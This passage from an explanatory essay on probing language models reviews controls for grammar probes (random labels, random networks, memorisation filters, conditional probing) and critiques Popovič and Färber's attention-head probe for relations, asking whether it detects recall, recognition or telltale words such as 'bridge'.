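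On ELMo's word vectors, a multilayer probe was more accurate on random tags (96.3%) than on real ones (93.7%). Description length, where shorter is better, ranked them correctly, with 173 kilobits for the real tags and 302 for the random ones. Memorising takes a long description because the probe has to learn each word's tag separately. But the "bridge" rule can be described briefly, so a short description length does not rule it out either.

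### Removing the repeated words

Ray Choudhury and Kalra (2023), in *Implications of Annotation Artifacts in Edge Probing Test Datasets*, looked for the problem in the test data of 17 commonly used probing datasets, which cover ten tasks. In each, the probe predicts a label from the average activation of a word or phrase, or of two phrases.

The exact-memorisation rule uses no model activations. It looks up each test item in the training data and, if the item has only one label there, gives that label. The rule scores 98% on parts of speech in OntoNotes, a large annotated collection of texts, and 87% on one of the two datasets of names. It scores only 3% on SemEval, where the task is to classify the relation between two nouns.

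The highest figures look too high for the rule as described. On the *Wall Street Journal* texts the rule scores 97%, but Zhang and Bowman got 89.9% by giving each word its most common tag, and no rule that uses only the word should do much better than that. Their smaller vocabulary may explain part of the gap. Perhaps the count also includes words that had several tags in training, as long as the right one was among them.

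Ray Choudhury and Kalra then removed every test item that the rule gets right and retested their probes on the rest. For parts of speech in OntoNotes, this left about 4,100 of 212,121 words. They probed BERT, its successor RoBERTa, and copies of both with random weights. The table shows some results for linear probes on BERT. A loss is the drop in accuracy after filtering, as a percentage of the original accuracy.

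| Task | Rule's accuracy | Loss, trained | Loss, random | Filtered accuracy, trained | Filtered accuracy, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech (OntoNotes) | 98.1 | 15.5 | 71.9 | 81.6 | 17.4 |
| Types of name (CoNLL) | 86.9 | 9.2 | 34.5 | 88.0 | 54.3 |
| Who did what to whom (OntoNotes) | 32.1 | 7.5 | 12.8 | 67.8 | 44.5 |
| Whether one word depends on another (Penn Treebank) | 68.0 | 6.5 | 4.8 | 64.5 | 63.1 |
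| Relation between two nouns (SemEval) | 3.4 | 1.9 | 0.8 | 55.1 | 22.4 |

The random networks lost more accuracy than the trained ones in 11 of the 17 datasets, and in eight of those they lost more than twice as much. One of the 11, which tests whether phrases refer to the same thing, showed this pattern only after the researchers balanced its yes and no answers. In four of the other six datasets, the filter removed too few items to make much difference. In the last two, which test whether one word depends on another, the trained networks lost about as much as the random ones or slightly more.

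Ray Choudhury and Kalra partly defend simple probes. They argue that when probes score almost as well on random networks as on trained ones, much of the fault lies with test sets that reward memorising. After they removed the repeated items, ordinary linear probes separated trained from random networks on most datasets. They conclude that a more elaborate measure, description length, may be unnecessary when a dataset is large, but they do not reject it in general.

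I would not put too much weight on the filter, however.

The losses and filtered scores together imply that the linear probe scored about 97% on trained BERT and 62% on random BERT on the full OntoNotes test set, so the filter widened an existing gap. The kind of random network also matters. Voita and Titov kept ELMo's trained word vectors and randomised only the layers above them, while Ray Choudhury and Kalra randomised everything. In a fully random network, the vectors for "cat" and "dog" are no more alike than those for "cat" and "of", so a probe cannot apply what it learned about one word to a similar one. Some of the trained networks' lead may therefore come from better word vectors rather than context.

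The SemEval figure matters most for relations. The rule recognises a test item only if the same pair of words occurred in training, so its 3% accuracy shows that pairs rarely repeat, but single words may still do so. In one example from the dataset, "The shaman cured him with herbs", the correct label says that herbs are the instrument and the shaman is the one who uses them. "Herbs" could appear in training with "healer" and "doctor", always as an instrument, and a probe could learn to give that label whenever it sees "herbs". The filter would leave such an item in the test set. A lexical split, which keeps every test word out of the training pairs, would remove it.

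Voita and Titov's results suggest that a probe can predict many of the labels in this task from the words alone. A probe that received only ELMo's word vectors for the two phrases, with no information about the rest of the sentence, chose the right one of 19 labels 55.8% of the time. Accuracy rose to 77.0% with the trained layers and to about 69% with random layers. Because the word-vector probe received both phrases, we can't infer from its score how well a probe would do with a single word.

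### What remains beyond the words

Even a probe that reads one activation at a time can get information about neighbouring words. Kunz and Kuhlmann (2020), in *Classifier Probes May Just Learn from Linear Context Features*, trained probes on BERT to name the words around a given word, out of a vocabulary of 8,282. At the best layers, the probes named the next word correctly 62.3% of the time and the previous word 51.2%. Two words away, accuracy was 24.2%. Before the first layer, where the vectors carry no context, accuracy was at most about 12%. These figures probably understate how much information about nearby words a probe can use, because a probe that cannot name the exact neighbour may still detect that it was some form of "eat", for example.

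Kunz and Kuhlmann ask researchers to rule out the context-only hypothesis, their term for the idea that a grammar probe uses only the identities of nearby words and works out the grammar on its own. In their view, the usual controls cannot rule it out. Random labels test only whether the probe can memorise words. A random network also mixes in information about neighbouring words, but a trained network may store that information in a form the probe can use more easily. The probe could then score higher on the trained network even if that network encodes no grammar.

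Zhang and Bowman found that untrained LSTMs preserve neighbouring words better than trained ones, which is some evidence against the hypothesis, at least for those networks. It isn't conclusive, because a trained network could lose the exact word but keep a rough category that is more useful to the probe. Whether such a category counts as grammar depends partly on how one defines grammar.

Another approach is to test probes on words that have no meaning. In *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?*, Hall Maudslay and Cotterell (2021) trained probes on normal sentences to predict which words are grammatically linked. They then tested the probes on sentences in which invented words of the same grammatical form replaced the nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs, as in Lewis Carroll's poem "Jabberwocky". The sentence structure stayed the same, so a probe that relies only on grammar should have done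 as well as it did on normal sentences.

Without familiar words, the share of links that one type of probe found fell by an average of 15.4 percentage points across BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2. BERT still scored 20.4 points above a baseline of static word vectors, so the probe's results did not depend entirely on familiar words. With another type of probe, which predicts how many links separate two words, GPT-2 did slightly worse than a rule that links each word to the next.

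The drop shows that the probes relied on meaning, but it is weaker evidence about the models. Hall Maudslay and Cotterell point out that a fair test of the models would also train the probes on nonsense sentences, but they had too few invented words to do this. Such words were also very rare in the models' training data, and that alone may have made the models' activations less orderly.

Conditional probing asks directly what the activations add to the words. The usual method is to subtract the score of a probe on word vectors from the score of a probe on activations. Suppose that the word alone settles the part of speech in 90% of cases, and that some layer encodes only the other 10%. The subtraction gives a large negative number, as if the layer were useless, although it holds exactly the information that the words lack. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*,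 give the word vector to both probes instead:

$$\text{Perf}([B; \phi(X)]) - \text{Perf}([B; \mathbf{0}])$$

Here *B* is the word's static vector, *φ(X)* is its activation, the semicolon joins the two end to end, and **0** is a row of zeros in place of the activation. In the example, the result is up to 10 percentage points.

They measured performance in bits of information about the label. For parts of speech in ELMo, subtraction gives 0.20 bits for the first layer and 0.16 for the second, while conditional probing gives 0.22 and 0.20. The second layer looked worse under subtraction largely because it had lost information that the word vector already supplies. In RoBERTa, the part-of-speech information that the layers add also lasts into deeper layers than subtraction suggests.

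The result depends on what the baseline *B* includes. Hewitt and colleagues included only the word itself, so anything a probe learns from neighbouring words is still credited to the activation. For a relation probe, where "bridge" can appear anywhere in the sentence, *B* would have to include every word in the sentence.

### Controls in recent studies

ELMo, BERT and GPT-2 are now mostly of historical interest, and their scores are weak evidence about current models. But several of the controls are still in use. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026), for example, applies random labels to probes for parts of speech, grammatical dependencies and names, much as Hewitt and Liang did.

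Belinkov noted that it is less clear how to apply control tasks to properties of whole sentences, and some newer studies have adapted them. The probes in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) predict whether an activation from a model's written-out reasoning works when the researchers copy it into another run. Success depends partly on where in the reasoning the activation comes from, so the control task assigns random labels to positions instead of words. A further control shuffles the real labels among activations at the same position. All 50 main probes beat this second control, by an average AUC margin of about 0.28 on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and about 0.26 on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. One could test whether a probe relies on a telltale word in the same way, by shuffling the relation labels among sentences that contain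 "bridge". A probe that used only that word would do no better on the real labels than on the shuffled ones.

Random networks also remain a common baseline. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) compares a trained model with 100 copies that keep its word vectors but have random layers, which shows how much the score varies by chance. Such comparisons can still cast doubt on a probe's result. *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (2025) studies a network that designs molecules, and its probes for drug-likeness scored barely higher on the trained network (0.586) than on an untrained one (0.581).

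Description length appears in *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (2025). *Preliminary Insights in Chronos Frequency Data Understanding and Reconstruction* (2026) combines it with a control task to study a time-series model. Outside probing, *Disjoint Processing Mechanisms of Hierarchical and Linear Grammars in Large Language Models* (2025) uses nonsense sentences to test how well large language models handle grammar when the words are unfamiliar.

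The control most relevant to the "bridge" problem is a word-only baseline. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026) uses one when probing for moral content. It trains a predictor on TF-IDF scores, which count the words in a text and give more weight to rare ones, and requires the activation probe to beat this predictor by at least ten percentage points. Unlike a random-label control, this baseline can pick up any single word that correlates with the label.

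## A probe that reads relations from attention heads

The controls for grammar probes deal mostly with single words, but a relation involves two entities and what the sentence says about them. A probe for relations therefore needs a position in the text where the model has combined this information. Popovič and Färber, whose probe for "crosses" supplied the "bridge" example, chose the position just before the model produces the name of the second entity. Their probe reads what each attention head adds to the activation there.

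### How a model retrieves a fact

The choice of position builds on an account of factual recall by Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*. They studied how GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, two older models, complete sentences such as "Beats Music is owned by" with the right word, here "Apple". They describe three steps:

1. The early layers enrich the activation at the last token of the subject ("Music") with many facts about the subject.
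2. Attention heads carry information about the relation ("is owned by") to the last token of the text, where the answer will come.
3. In later layers, attention heads use this information to extract the matching fact from the subject's activation.

The evidence comes mainly from blocking attention. When the researchers stopped the last token from attending to the subject for several consecutive layers, the probability of the answer fell by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the other words reduced it by 35 to 45%, and did so at earlier layers, so they think the relation reaches the last token before the subject does. They also converted the subject's activation into a ranking of the model's vocabulary. In the upper layers, nearly half of the top 50 tokens were words that appear in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject.

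Geva and colleagues analysed only facts that the models completed correctly. Saynova and colleagues later rechecked what appears to be the same GPT-2 XL sample, so the earlier account may describe a mixture of recall and guessing.

Later work gives the relation a larger role. *Relation Also Knows* (2025) criticises earlier accounts for focusing on the subject. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) identifies "relation heads", which get at least ten times as much of their direct effect on the answer from the relation words as from the subject. If the question were about a country's capital, such a head would promote many capitals at once, whichever country was named. Preliminary results suggest that these heads depend more on the subject in larger models. Still, a signal for "capital of" can evidently reach the last token even if the model has retrieved nothing about the country.

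### What one head contributes

Each layer adds two vectors to a token's activation:

$$x^{l} = x^{l-1} + a^{l} + m^{l}$$

Here *a* comes from the layer's attention heads and *m* from a small feed-forward network, called an MLP, that processes each token separately. The running total is known as the residual stream. The attention term is itself a sum with one part per head, and Popovič and Färber write the part from head *h* at position *t* as

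$$\Delta_h(t) = W_{O,h}\left(\sum_j \mathrm{Attn}_h(t,j)\,V_h(j)\right)$$

Here *V<sub>h</sub>(j)* is a vector that the head computes from the activation of token *j*, and Attn<sub>h</sub>(*t*, *j*) is the attention weight. The matrix *W<sub>O,h</sub>* converts the weighted sum into a vector of the same length as the residual stream.

A linear probe can do more with the heads' separate contributions than with their total. If, for "spouse", one head raises an entry of the residual stream and another lowers it by the same amount, the total does not change, but a probe given both contributions can still use the difference. Keeping only the formula's term for one token *j*, such as the last token of the subject, gives the part of a head's contribution that comes directly from that token.

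### The fill-in-the-blanks prompt

Language models process text from left to right, so a probe applied just before the second entity in an ordinary sentence would miss any words after that entity. To avoid this, Popovič and Färber first give the model the whole sentence with the entity names blanked out and prompt it to fill in the blanks.

One of their examples is the Indian actor Jackie Shroff and his son Tiger Shroff, whose relation in the dataset is "child". The prompt describes a woman as "the wife of Bollywood actor, __ and mother of __ and Krishna Shroff". The answer repeats the sentence with the first blank filled in, up to "Jackie Shroff and mother of". The probe reads the model here, just before the name Tiger Shroff. The model has already processed the words after the second blank, but not the name that fills it.

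When the object comes before the subject in a sentence, the researchers blank out only the object. If they blanked out both, the model would be about to produce the subject when the probe reads it.

### Training on a handful of sentences

The sentences come from FewRel, a dataset of 100 relations with 700 sentences each. According to *A Few-Shot Learning Focused Survey on Recent Named Entity Recognition* (2023), the sentences are from Wikipedia and crowd workers labelled them. Popovič and Färber used the 16 relations in FewRel's validation set.

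In each round of the test, they draw five relations at random and five training sentences for each. They train a new linear probe on these 25 sentences and use it to sort further sentences into the same five relations. They average the accuracy over 500 such rounds and repeat the procedure with five random seeds.

The largest model the researchers tested, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, has 32 layers with 32 heads each, and every head contributes a vector of 4,096 entries. This makes about 4.2 million numbers at one position, too many for the probe to use sensibly. For every relation, the researchers therefore rank the training sentences by each number. A number gets a high score if the sentences that express the relation come out at the top. The probe receives the 3,000 highest-scoring numbers per relation, though 1,000 or 5,000 work about as well.

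The table shows the range of accuracy, in per cent, across four models: Llama 3 with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, and Qwen3 with 4 billion. Guessing would give 20%.

| What the probe reads | Five examples per relation | One example per relation |
|---|---|---|
| Contributions of separate heads | 89.7–91.1 | 37.6–42.8 |
| Full attention state | 75.1–86.8 | 58.6–65.9 |
| Full MLP state | 80.4–86.4 | 38.4–70.9 |
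| Separate heads, from the subject's last token only | 64.6–65.3 | 28.4–29.5 |

The separate heads clearly work best with five examples per relation, but with one example they do much worse than the full attention state, probably in part because of the selection step. With only five training sentences, one for each relation, about one number in five ranks the right sentence first by luck. In the largest model, that amounts to more than 800,000 numbers, so which 3,000 are selected is largely arbitrary. With five examples per relation, only about one number in 53,000 would rank all five right sentences at the top by luck. The full attention state goes through the same selection, but each of its numbers combines many heads and may be less noisy.

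Accuracy drops to about 65% when the probe receives only what comes directly from the subject's last token. Most of the useful information seems to reach the probe from other words, which fits the second step in Geva and colleagues' account. However, by the time a head reads "Shroff", the activation there already contains information from the blanked-out sentence before it, so even the 65% may partly depend on words like "mother".

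### Why "constellation" is easy and "spouse" is hard

The probe's task is harder when it has to choose among all 16 relations. F1, averaged over the relations, is 68.0%, 70.0% and 72.1% for the three Llama models in order of size, and 66.8% for Qwen, but it differs greatly between relations. The table gives some of the results for the 8-billion-parameter model, along with how many different objects each relation has in Wikidata and how many Wikidata relations connect a typical pair of entities that has the relation.

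| Relation | Different objects | Relations linking the pair | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constellation | 88 | 1.00 | 99.2 |
| Voice type | 96 | 1.01 | 90.7 |
| Crosses | 15,572 | 1.09 | 89.6 |
| Sport | 2,170 | 1.00 | 76.1 |
| Follows | 1,706,612 | 1.94 | 69.8 |
| Child | 1,216,423 | 2.00 | 47.6 |
| Mother | 371,609 | 2.00 | 46.5 |
| Spouse | 826,642 | 2.03 | 40.7 |
| Part of | 576,931 | 1.66 | 39.8 |

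The probe tends to do worse on relations with many possible objects and on relations whose pairs have other links. Across all 16 relations in this model, the rank correlation with precision (the share of the probe's predictions of a relation that are correct) is about −0.89 for the number of objects and −0.84 for the number of links. Popovič and Färber also report that precision is higher when a relation's sentences share more words and when the probe's evidence comes from fewer heads.

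They suggest two explanations for the first pair of correlations. Relations with many objects may be more generic and therefore hard for the model itself to identify. And if several relations hold between the same two entities, the model may represent those relations in overlapping directions, which a linear probe cannot separate well. They add that their analysis can't distinguish between these explanations. The order of the 16 relations is also nearly the same on both properties, with a correlation of about 0.85, so further analysis of this dataset is unlikely to separate their effects.

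The second explanation may rely too heavily on the number of links. Values close to 2 for "mother", "child" and "follows" suggest that the count includes the same fact recorded in the opposite direction. In Norse mythology, for example, Angrboða is the mother of the World Serpent, so the World Serpent is her child. Both relations are among the 16, and FewRel's sentence for this pair calls the serpent the "middle child" although the correct label is "mother". To choose the correct label, the probe has to identify which of the two is the subject.

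Entity types could also explain much of the pattern. "Constellation" is the only one of the 16 relations that links a star or galaxy to a constellation, so a probe could identify it from the types alone. "Mother", "child" and "spouse" all link one person to another. A probe that detected only that both entities were people, and picked one of the three relations at random, would score about 33% on each. The actual scores are between 38% and 48% across all four models.

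### Recognising a relation or recalling a fact

The prompt contains the sentence that expresses the relation, so the probe need not be detecting recall, although the paper's title, *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall*, suggests that it is. The model needs stored knowledge to produce the name Tiger Shroff, but not to work out from "wife of" and "mother of" that the missing name belongs to a child of the couple.

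Popovič and Färber do not report whether the models then produced the right name, so the probe's successes may include many sentences about people the models know nothing about. It would help to compare the probe's accuracy on sentences where the model gets the name right with its accuracy on the rest.

The results for different model sizes also point towards recognition. Larger models usually store more facts, so a probe that depended on stored facts should be considerably more accurate on them. But with five relations, accuracy is 90.3% for the model with 1 billion parameters and 91.1% for the one with 8 billion. With 16 relations, the gap is about four points, which better reading could explain as easily as better memory.

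Even so, the probe may be detecting a real part of the recall process. In the account by Geva and colleagues, the model has to bring the relation to this position before it can retrieve the object. The probe could be picking up that information, which, like a database query, would be present whether or not the model has stored the answer.

Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026), in *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, tried to separate memory from reading directly. They made two kinds of Wikipedia passage for models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They removed a name from the passage if the model could produce it from memory, and left it in if the model could only get it by reading. A linear probe on the first token of the answer distinguished the two cases with an F1 of about 0.92. A classifier that used only the words of the passages reached 0.65 to 0.68, so word cues revealed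 some, but not most, of the difference between the cases.

This probe may partly detect whether the answer appears in the passage rather than where the model got it. When Brink and colleagues placed the correct answer in an unrelated passage, the linear probe's score fell to 0.72, and a multilayer probe's fell almost to chance. On questions that a model could answer from either memory or the passage, the linear probe classified 87% of answers as read from the passage. If those classifications are right, models mostly rely on the text when it contains the answer. The experiment concerned names, but a model with the same tendency for relations would seldom retrieve one from memory when the sentence it is reading already expresses one.

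FewRel makes the distinction harder to draw because its sentences come from Wikipedia, which many language models are trained on. A model may have already seen the sentence it is asked to complete. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) reports that existing methods for tracing an answer back to the supplied text fail when that text overlaps with the model's stored knowledge.

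### Shortcuts in relation extraction

Recognising a stated relation would still be an achievement if the probe identified it from what the sentence says about the two entities. Research on relation extraction, the task of finding such relations in text, gives reasons to doubt that it does. The systems studied, mostly versions of BERT trained for the task, often did well without connecting the relation to the right entities.

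Peng, Gao and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from Context or Names?*, gave three such systems only the two names, only the sentence with the names removed, or both. The table shows their percentage accuracy on FewRel, again with five relations and five examples of each, and on a later version of the dataset with biomedical texts.

| Input | Wikipedia sentences | Biomedical sentences |
|---|---|---|
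| Names only | 80–84 | 41–44 |
| Sentence without names | 93–96 | 78–84 |
| Both | 95–97 | 83–88 |

On the Wikipedia sentences, the systems that Peng and colleagues tested reached more than 80% accuracy from the two names alone, without the sentence. This is only a rough baseline for the relation probe's 90%, because those systems had already trained on FewRel's other relations, while the probe had 25 sentences. The probe also never sees the second name, although it can often infer what type of thing is missing. For example, only a person fits after "mother of".

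The names seem to provide mostly type information. On TACRED, a large dataset of news and web sentences, Peng and colleagues replaced each name with a label such as "person" or "date". BERT's F1 was 0.686 with the labels and 0.683 with the names, but only 0.570 when they removed both. Using types is sensible because they rule out some relations, such as a date being someone's mother, but a system can do this without reading the sentence.

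Specific names can also mislead a system. In an example from *How Fragile is Relation Extraction under Entity Replacements?* (2023), a system correctly found no relation between two marked entities in a sentence about a Zambian official who signed a loan agreement. With the names of a women's association and a local chapter in their place, it labeled one as a member of the other, though the rest of the sentence was the same.

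A system can also find the right relation but attach it to the wrong person. Rosenman, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Exposing Shallow Heuristics of Relation Extraction Models with Challenge Data*, discuss a sentence that begins "Ed was born in 1561, the son of John". Systems trained on TACRED tend to correctly give 1561 as Ed's birth date, but also give it as John's. These systems check that the sentence mentions a birth and that the marked entities are a person and a date, but not that the date is that person's birth date.

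To measure this, Rosenman and colleagues collected 3,000 Wikipedia sentences in which a system based on SpanBERT, a variant of BERT, had assigned the same relation to at least two pairs of entities. They then labelled the pairs by hand. The system was right on 89.7% of the pairs that had the relation and 42.5% of those that did not. The second figure is low partly because they chose the sentences using the system's own suspicious predictions. But three other systems were also more accurate on pairs that had the relation (70 to 84%) than on those that did not (63 to 65%).

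The training data rarely required the systems to learn the difference, since only 17.2% of TACRED's sentences have labels for more than one pair. When Rosenman and colleagues added half of their examples to the training data, the SpanBERT system's accuracy on false pairs in the other half rose from 41.6% to 83.4%. Its score on TACRED barely changed, so the ordinary test would not have revealed the problem or the improvement.

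The relation probe faces an easier test than these systems did. Every sentence in its data expresses one of the relations it can choose from, and Popovič and Färber acknowledge that they did not test sentences with no relation. Others have criticised FewRel for the same kind of simplicity. *Revisiting Few-shot Relation Classification* (2021) objects that all its relations are equally common and that most of its entities have proper names. A second version of FewRel added a "none of the above" option, but *Towards Realistic Few-Shot Relation Extraction* (2024) still considers the dataset unrealistic.

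Chakma, Surdeanu and Blanco (2026), in *Structured Semantic Information Helps Retrieve Better Examples for In-Context Learning*, built a version of FewRel from six of its relations, in which the right answer is "no relation" 95% of the time. A filter first discards 86% of the candidate relations by comparing the types of the two entities with the types each relation allows. Their language models then judge whether the remaining relations hold. In the original FewRel, a system gets credit for ruling out relations by type. When most pairs have no relation, the system must still determine whether the sentence links two entities whose types fit.

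Chakma and colleagues also left out a dataset of *New York Times* articles because language models given only the names did much better on it than on the other two datasets. They attribute this to the models' knowledge of famous people. Using names alone comes closer to testing recall, since no sentence states the relation. However, the names can still give clues to the relation, such as the shared surname of Jackie Shroff and Tiger Shroff.

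The Shroff sentence could be used for a stricter test of recognition. If it named the woman, it would express three relations: she is Jackie's spouse, Tiger is her child, and Tiger is Jackie's child. One could mark each pair in turn, in both directions, without changing the wording. A probe that responds only to the presence of "wife" or "mother" would give the same answer for every pair, while a probe that tracks who is related to whom would have to change its answer from "spouse" to "child" to "mother".

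## Testing whether the relation probe relies on telltale words

A probe that chooses among 16 relations could classify many sentences correctly from one characteristic word in each. Popovič and Färber had two reasons to suspect that their probe did this. It was more precise on relations whose sentences share vocabulary, and "bridge" was among the words that most influenced a correct prediction of "crosses".

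Other classifiers that learn a relation from a few sentences also do better when the words match. *Revisiting Few-shot Relation Classification* found that the vocabulary overlap between a new sentence and a training sentence averaged 17% when the classifier recognised the relation and 12% when it missed it.

The position the probe reads may add to the problem. On one of their two datasets, Rizwan and colleagues found that shared words misled sentence comparisons more often when the comparisons used only the last token's activation than when they used the average over all tokens. Even models trained to compare meanings had trouble when only the relation or an attribute changed, though they almost never failed when the changed word was a name.

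### Measuring shared vocabulary

To measure how similar a relation's sentences are in wording, Popovič and Färber used TF-IDF (term frequency times inverse document frequency), a standard way to find the words that characterise a text. A common version gives word *w* in text *d* the weight

$$\text{tfidf}(w, d) = \text{tf}(w, d) \times \log\frac{N}{\text{df}(w)}$$

where tf is the number of times *w* occurs in *d*, *N* is the number of texts and df is the number of texts that contain *w*. Suppose there are 16 texts and all of them contain "the". Its weight is then zero however often it occurs, because log 1 = 0. If a text contains "river" four times and only one other text mentions rivers, "river" gets a weight of 4 × log 8, or about 8.3.

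Each sentence becomes a list of such weights. The similarity of two sentences is the cosine of the angle between their lists, which is 0 if they share no weighted words. For each relation, Popovič and Färber took the median similarity over pairs of its sentences. The highest medians were 0.050 for the original language of a film or television programme and 0.048 for "crosses". Eight relations had a median of zero, including "mother", "child" and "spouse". For the model with 8 billion parameters, the rank correlation between a relation's median similarity and the probe's precision is about 0.84.

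This correlation is weaker evidence of a shortcut than it looks. The eight relations with a similarity above zero also have the fewest possible objects and are the ones on which the probe is most precise. Among those eight, the rank correlation is only about 0.24. The data mostly compare specific relations such as "constellation" with general ones such as "part of", which differ in more than wording.

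A relation can have cue words even if its median is zero. If "wife" occurs in 60% of the sentences for "spouse", only 36% of random sentence pairs share the word, so the median can still be zero.

### Dividing a prediction among heads and tokens

Popovič and Färber therefore looked for the words behind each prediction. A linear probe makes this fairly easy because its score is a sum. For relation *c*, the score is

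$$s_c = b_c + \sum_m W_{c,m}\,x_m$$

where each *x<sub>m</sub>* is one of the selected numbers, taken from one attention head's contribution, and *W<sub>c,m</sub>* is its weight.

To explain why the probe chose "crosses", one has to explain why "crosses" beat the other relations. A word that raises every relation's score by the same amount makes no difference. So for the predicted relation *ĉ*, Popovič and Färber subtract an average of the other relations' weights:

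$$\Delta W_m = W_{\hat{c},m} - \sum_{c \neq \hat{c}} \pi_c W_{c,m}, \qquad \pi_c = \frac{e^{s_c}}{\sum_{c' \neq \hat{c}} e^{s_{c'}}}$$

The shares *π<sub>c</sub>* add up to one and give more influence to close rivals. For two rivals that score 2 and 0, the shares are about 0.88 and 0.12.

Multiplying each number by its contrast weight and adding up the results for one head gives the HeadScore:

$$\text{HeadScore}(h) = \sum_{m \text{ in } h} \Delta W_m\,x_m$$

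A head's contribution is itself a sum of parts that come from individual tokens, so every *x<sub>m</sub>* splits into parts *x<sub>m</sub>(j)*, one for each token *j*. Applying the same weights to these parts gives the TokenScore:

$$\text{TokenScore}(j) = \sum_m \Delta W_m\,x_m(j)$$

Positive scores are evidence for the predicted relation, and negative scores are evidence against it. The scores have the same total whether summed over all heads or all tokens. This total is the predicted relation's lead over the weighted average of its rivals, excluding the constants *b<sub>c</sub>*.

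Here is a made-up example with two numbers, whose contrast weights are 2 and −1, and three tokens.

| Token | Part of the first number | Part of the second number | TokenScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| crosses | 0.6 | 0.1 | 2 × 0.6 − 0.1 = 1.1 |
| bridge | 0.5 | −0.2 | 2 × 0.5 + 0.2 = 1.2 |
| the | 0.1 | 0.3 | 2 × 0.1 − 0.3 = −0.1 |
| Total | 1.2 | 0.2 | 2.2 |

If the two numbers come from different heads, the HeadScores are 2 × 1.2 = 2.4 and −1 × 0.2 = −0.2, which also add up to 2.2. In this example, "bridge" counts slightly more than the word that states the relation.

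More elaborate methods would not independently check this arithmetic. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) compares three popular ways of dividing a prediction among a probe's inputs: gradient times input, integrated gradients and SHAP. With a linear probe, all three reduce to the same formula, because each input's effect is always its weight times its value.

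Popovič and Färber also used HeadScores to see how concentrated the probe's evidence is. They ranked the heads by absolute HeadScore and counted how many it took to reach 95% of the total. The probe was more precise on relations that needed fewer heads. They suggest this count could help researchers judge a probe when labelled test data is scarce.

Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, found a similar pattern when they traced probe scores back through a model's earlier layers. In layers where a probe was more accurate, fewer components accounted for most of its score. The pattern was clearest for toxicity and weaker for truthfulness. But a probe that relies on a word cue could also have a very concentrated score, for example if a single head carried "bridge" to the last token.

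### Comparing the scores with the vocabulary

TokenScores often seemed sensible on inspection. When the probe was right, the word with the highest score often expressed the relation, and this happened more often than with attention weights or a gradient-based method. But words like "bridge" also scored highly, so Popovič and Färber tested how common this was.

In each round of the test, the probe learned from five sentences for each of the 16 relations, 80 in all. From the same training prompts, Popovič and Färber used TF-IDF to give every token a lexical score for each relation. The score is high if the token is typical of that relation compared with the other 15. For each test sentence, they then compared the TokenScores with the lexical scores for the relation that the probe had predicted. They report three measures:

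- **Rank correlation** shows whether tokens with higher TokenScores also tend to have higher lexical scores.
- **Share on supportive words** is the part of all positive TokenScores that falls on tokens with a lexical score above zero.
- **Strongly aligned errors** are wrong predictions with a rank correlation of at least 0.30 and a share of at least 50%.

In the example above, the positive TokenScores add up to 2.3. If "bridge" is the only token with a positive lexical score, the share is 1.2 out of 2.3, or 52%. If "crosses" also has a positive lexical score, the share is 100%.

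| Model | Rank correlation | Share on supportive words | Strongly aligned errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 1 billion parameters | 0.115 | 0.491 | 7.7% |
| Llama, 3 billion | 0.105 | 0.491 | 5.8% |
| Llama, 8 billion | 0.095 | 0.475 | 5.3% |
| Qwen, 4 billion | 0.099 | 0.490 | 5.9% |

Popovič and Färber conclude that word cues may contribute to the probe's decisions but do not seem to be the main factor. They call the last measure a conservative indicator of errors that a word shortcut could explain. They still consider the number of possible objects and the number of links between entities plausible reasons why some relations are harder than others.

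### Shortcuts that the measures could miss

A probe can rely completely on one word and still have a low rank correlation. Suppose a prompt has 100 tokens, "bridge" occurs in it twice, and no other token has a lexical score above zero. Suppose the probe gives nearly all its credit to "bridge" and tiny, random amounts to the other 98 tokens. The rank correlation is then only about 0.24, because it depends on the order of all 100 tokens and those 98 are tied on lexical score. A mistake by this probe would not count as strongly aligned, since 0.24 is below the threshold of 0.30. Real prompts have more words with positive scores, so the figure will vary, but a correlation of 0.1 is closer to strong reliance than it sounds.

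Lexical scores based on five sentences per relation are also noisy, and noise pulls correlations towards zero. If three quarters of the variation in the scores were noise, a true correlation of 0.2 would appear as about 0.1. Bao, Wu and colleagues (2019) faced the same problem in *Few-shot Text Classification with Distributional Signatures* when they tried to find the important words for a new category from a few examples. They treated such estimates as rough and trained a network to refine them.

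The noise might matter less here because the probe learned from the same five sentences and could have picked up the same accidental cues. But a cue can affect the probe even if the exact word doesn't appear again. If the training sentences mention bridges and the test sentence mentions a viaduct, the two words' activations are probably similar enough for the shortcut to work. "Viaduct" would have no higher a lexical score than any other word missing from the training sentences, so the comparison would count this as evidence against a cue.

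The share of about 0.49 is hard to interpret without a chance level. If about half of the tokens have positive lexical scores, randomly assigned credit would give about the same share. If only a tenth do, these words receive almost five times the credit expected by chance. The share also depends on the version of TF-IDF. The formula above gives zero weight to a word that occurs with all 16 relations, but some common versions add a constant that keeps its weight positive. The paper's appendices contain results for each relation and many more examples, but no chance level. Repeating the calculation with the lexical scores of a randomly chosen relation, instead of the predicted one, would provide one.

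The third measure covers only errors, but a useful shortcut would also produce correct predictions. The "bridge" rule, for example, is right 90% of the time, so counting only its errors would leave out most of its predictions. About 28% of the relation probe's predictions on the 8-billion-parameter model are wrong. Of these errors, 5.3% are strongly aligned, which is 1.5% of all predictions. Popovič and Färber do not report how many of the 72% that are correct meet the same thresholds.

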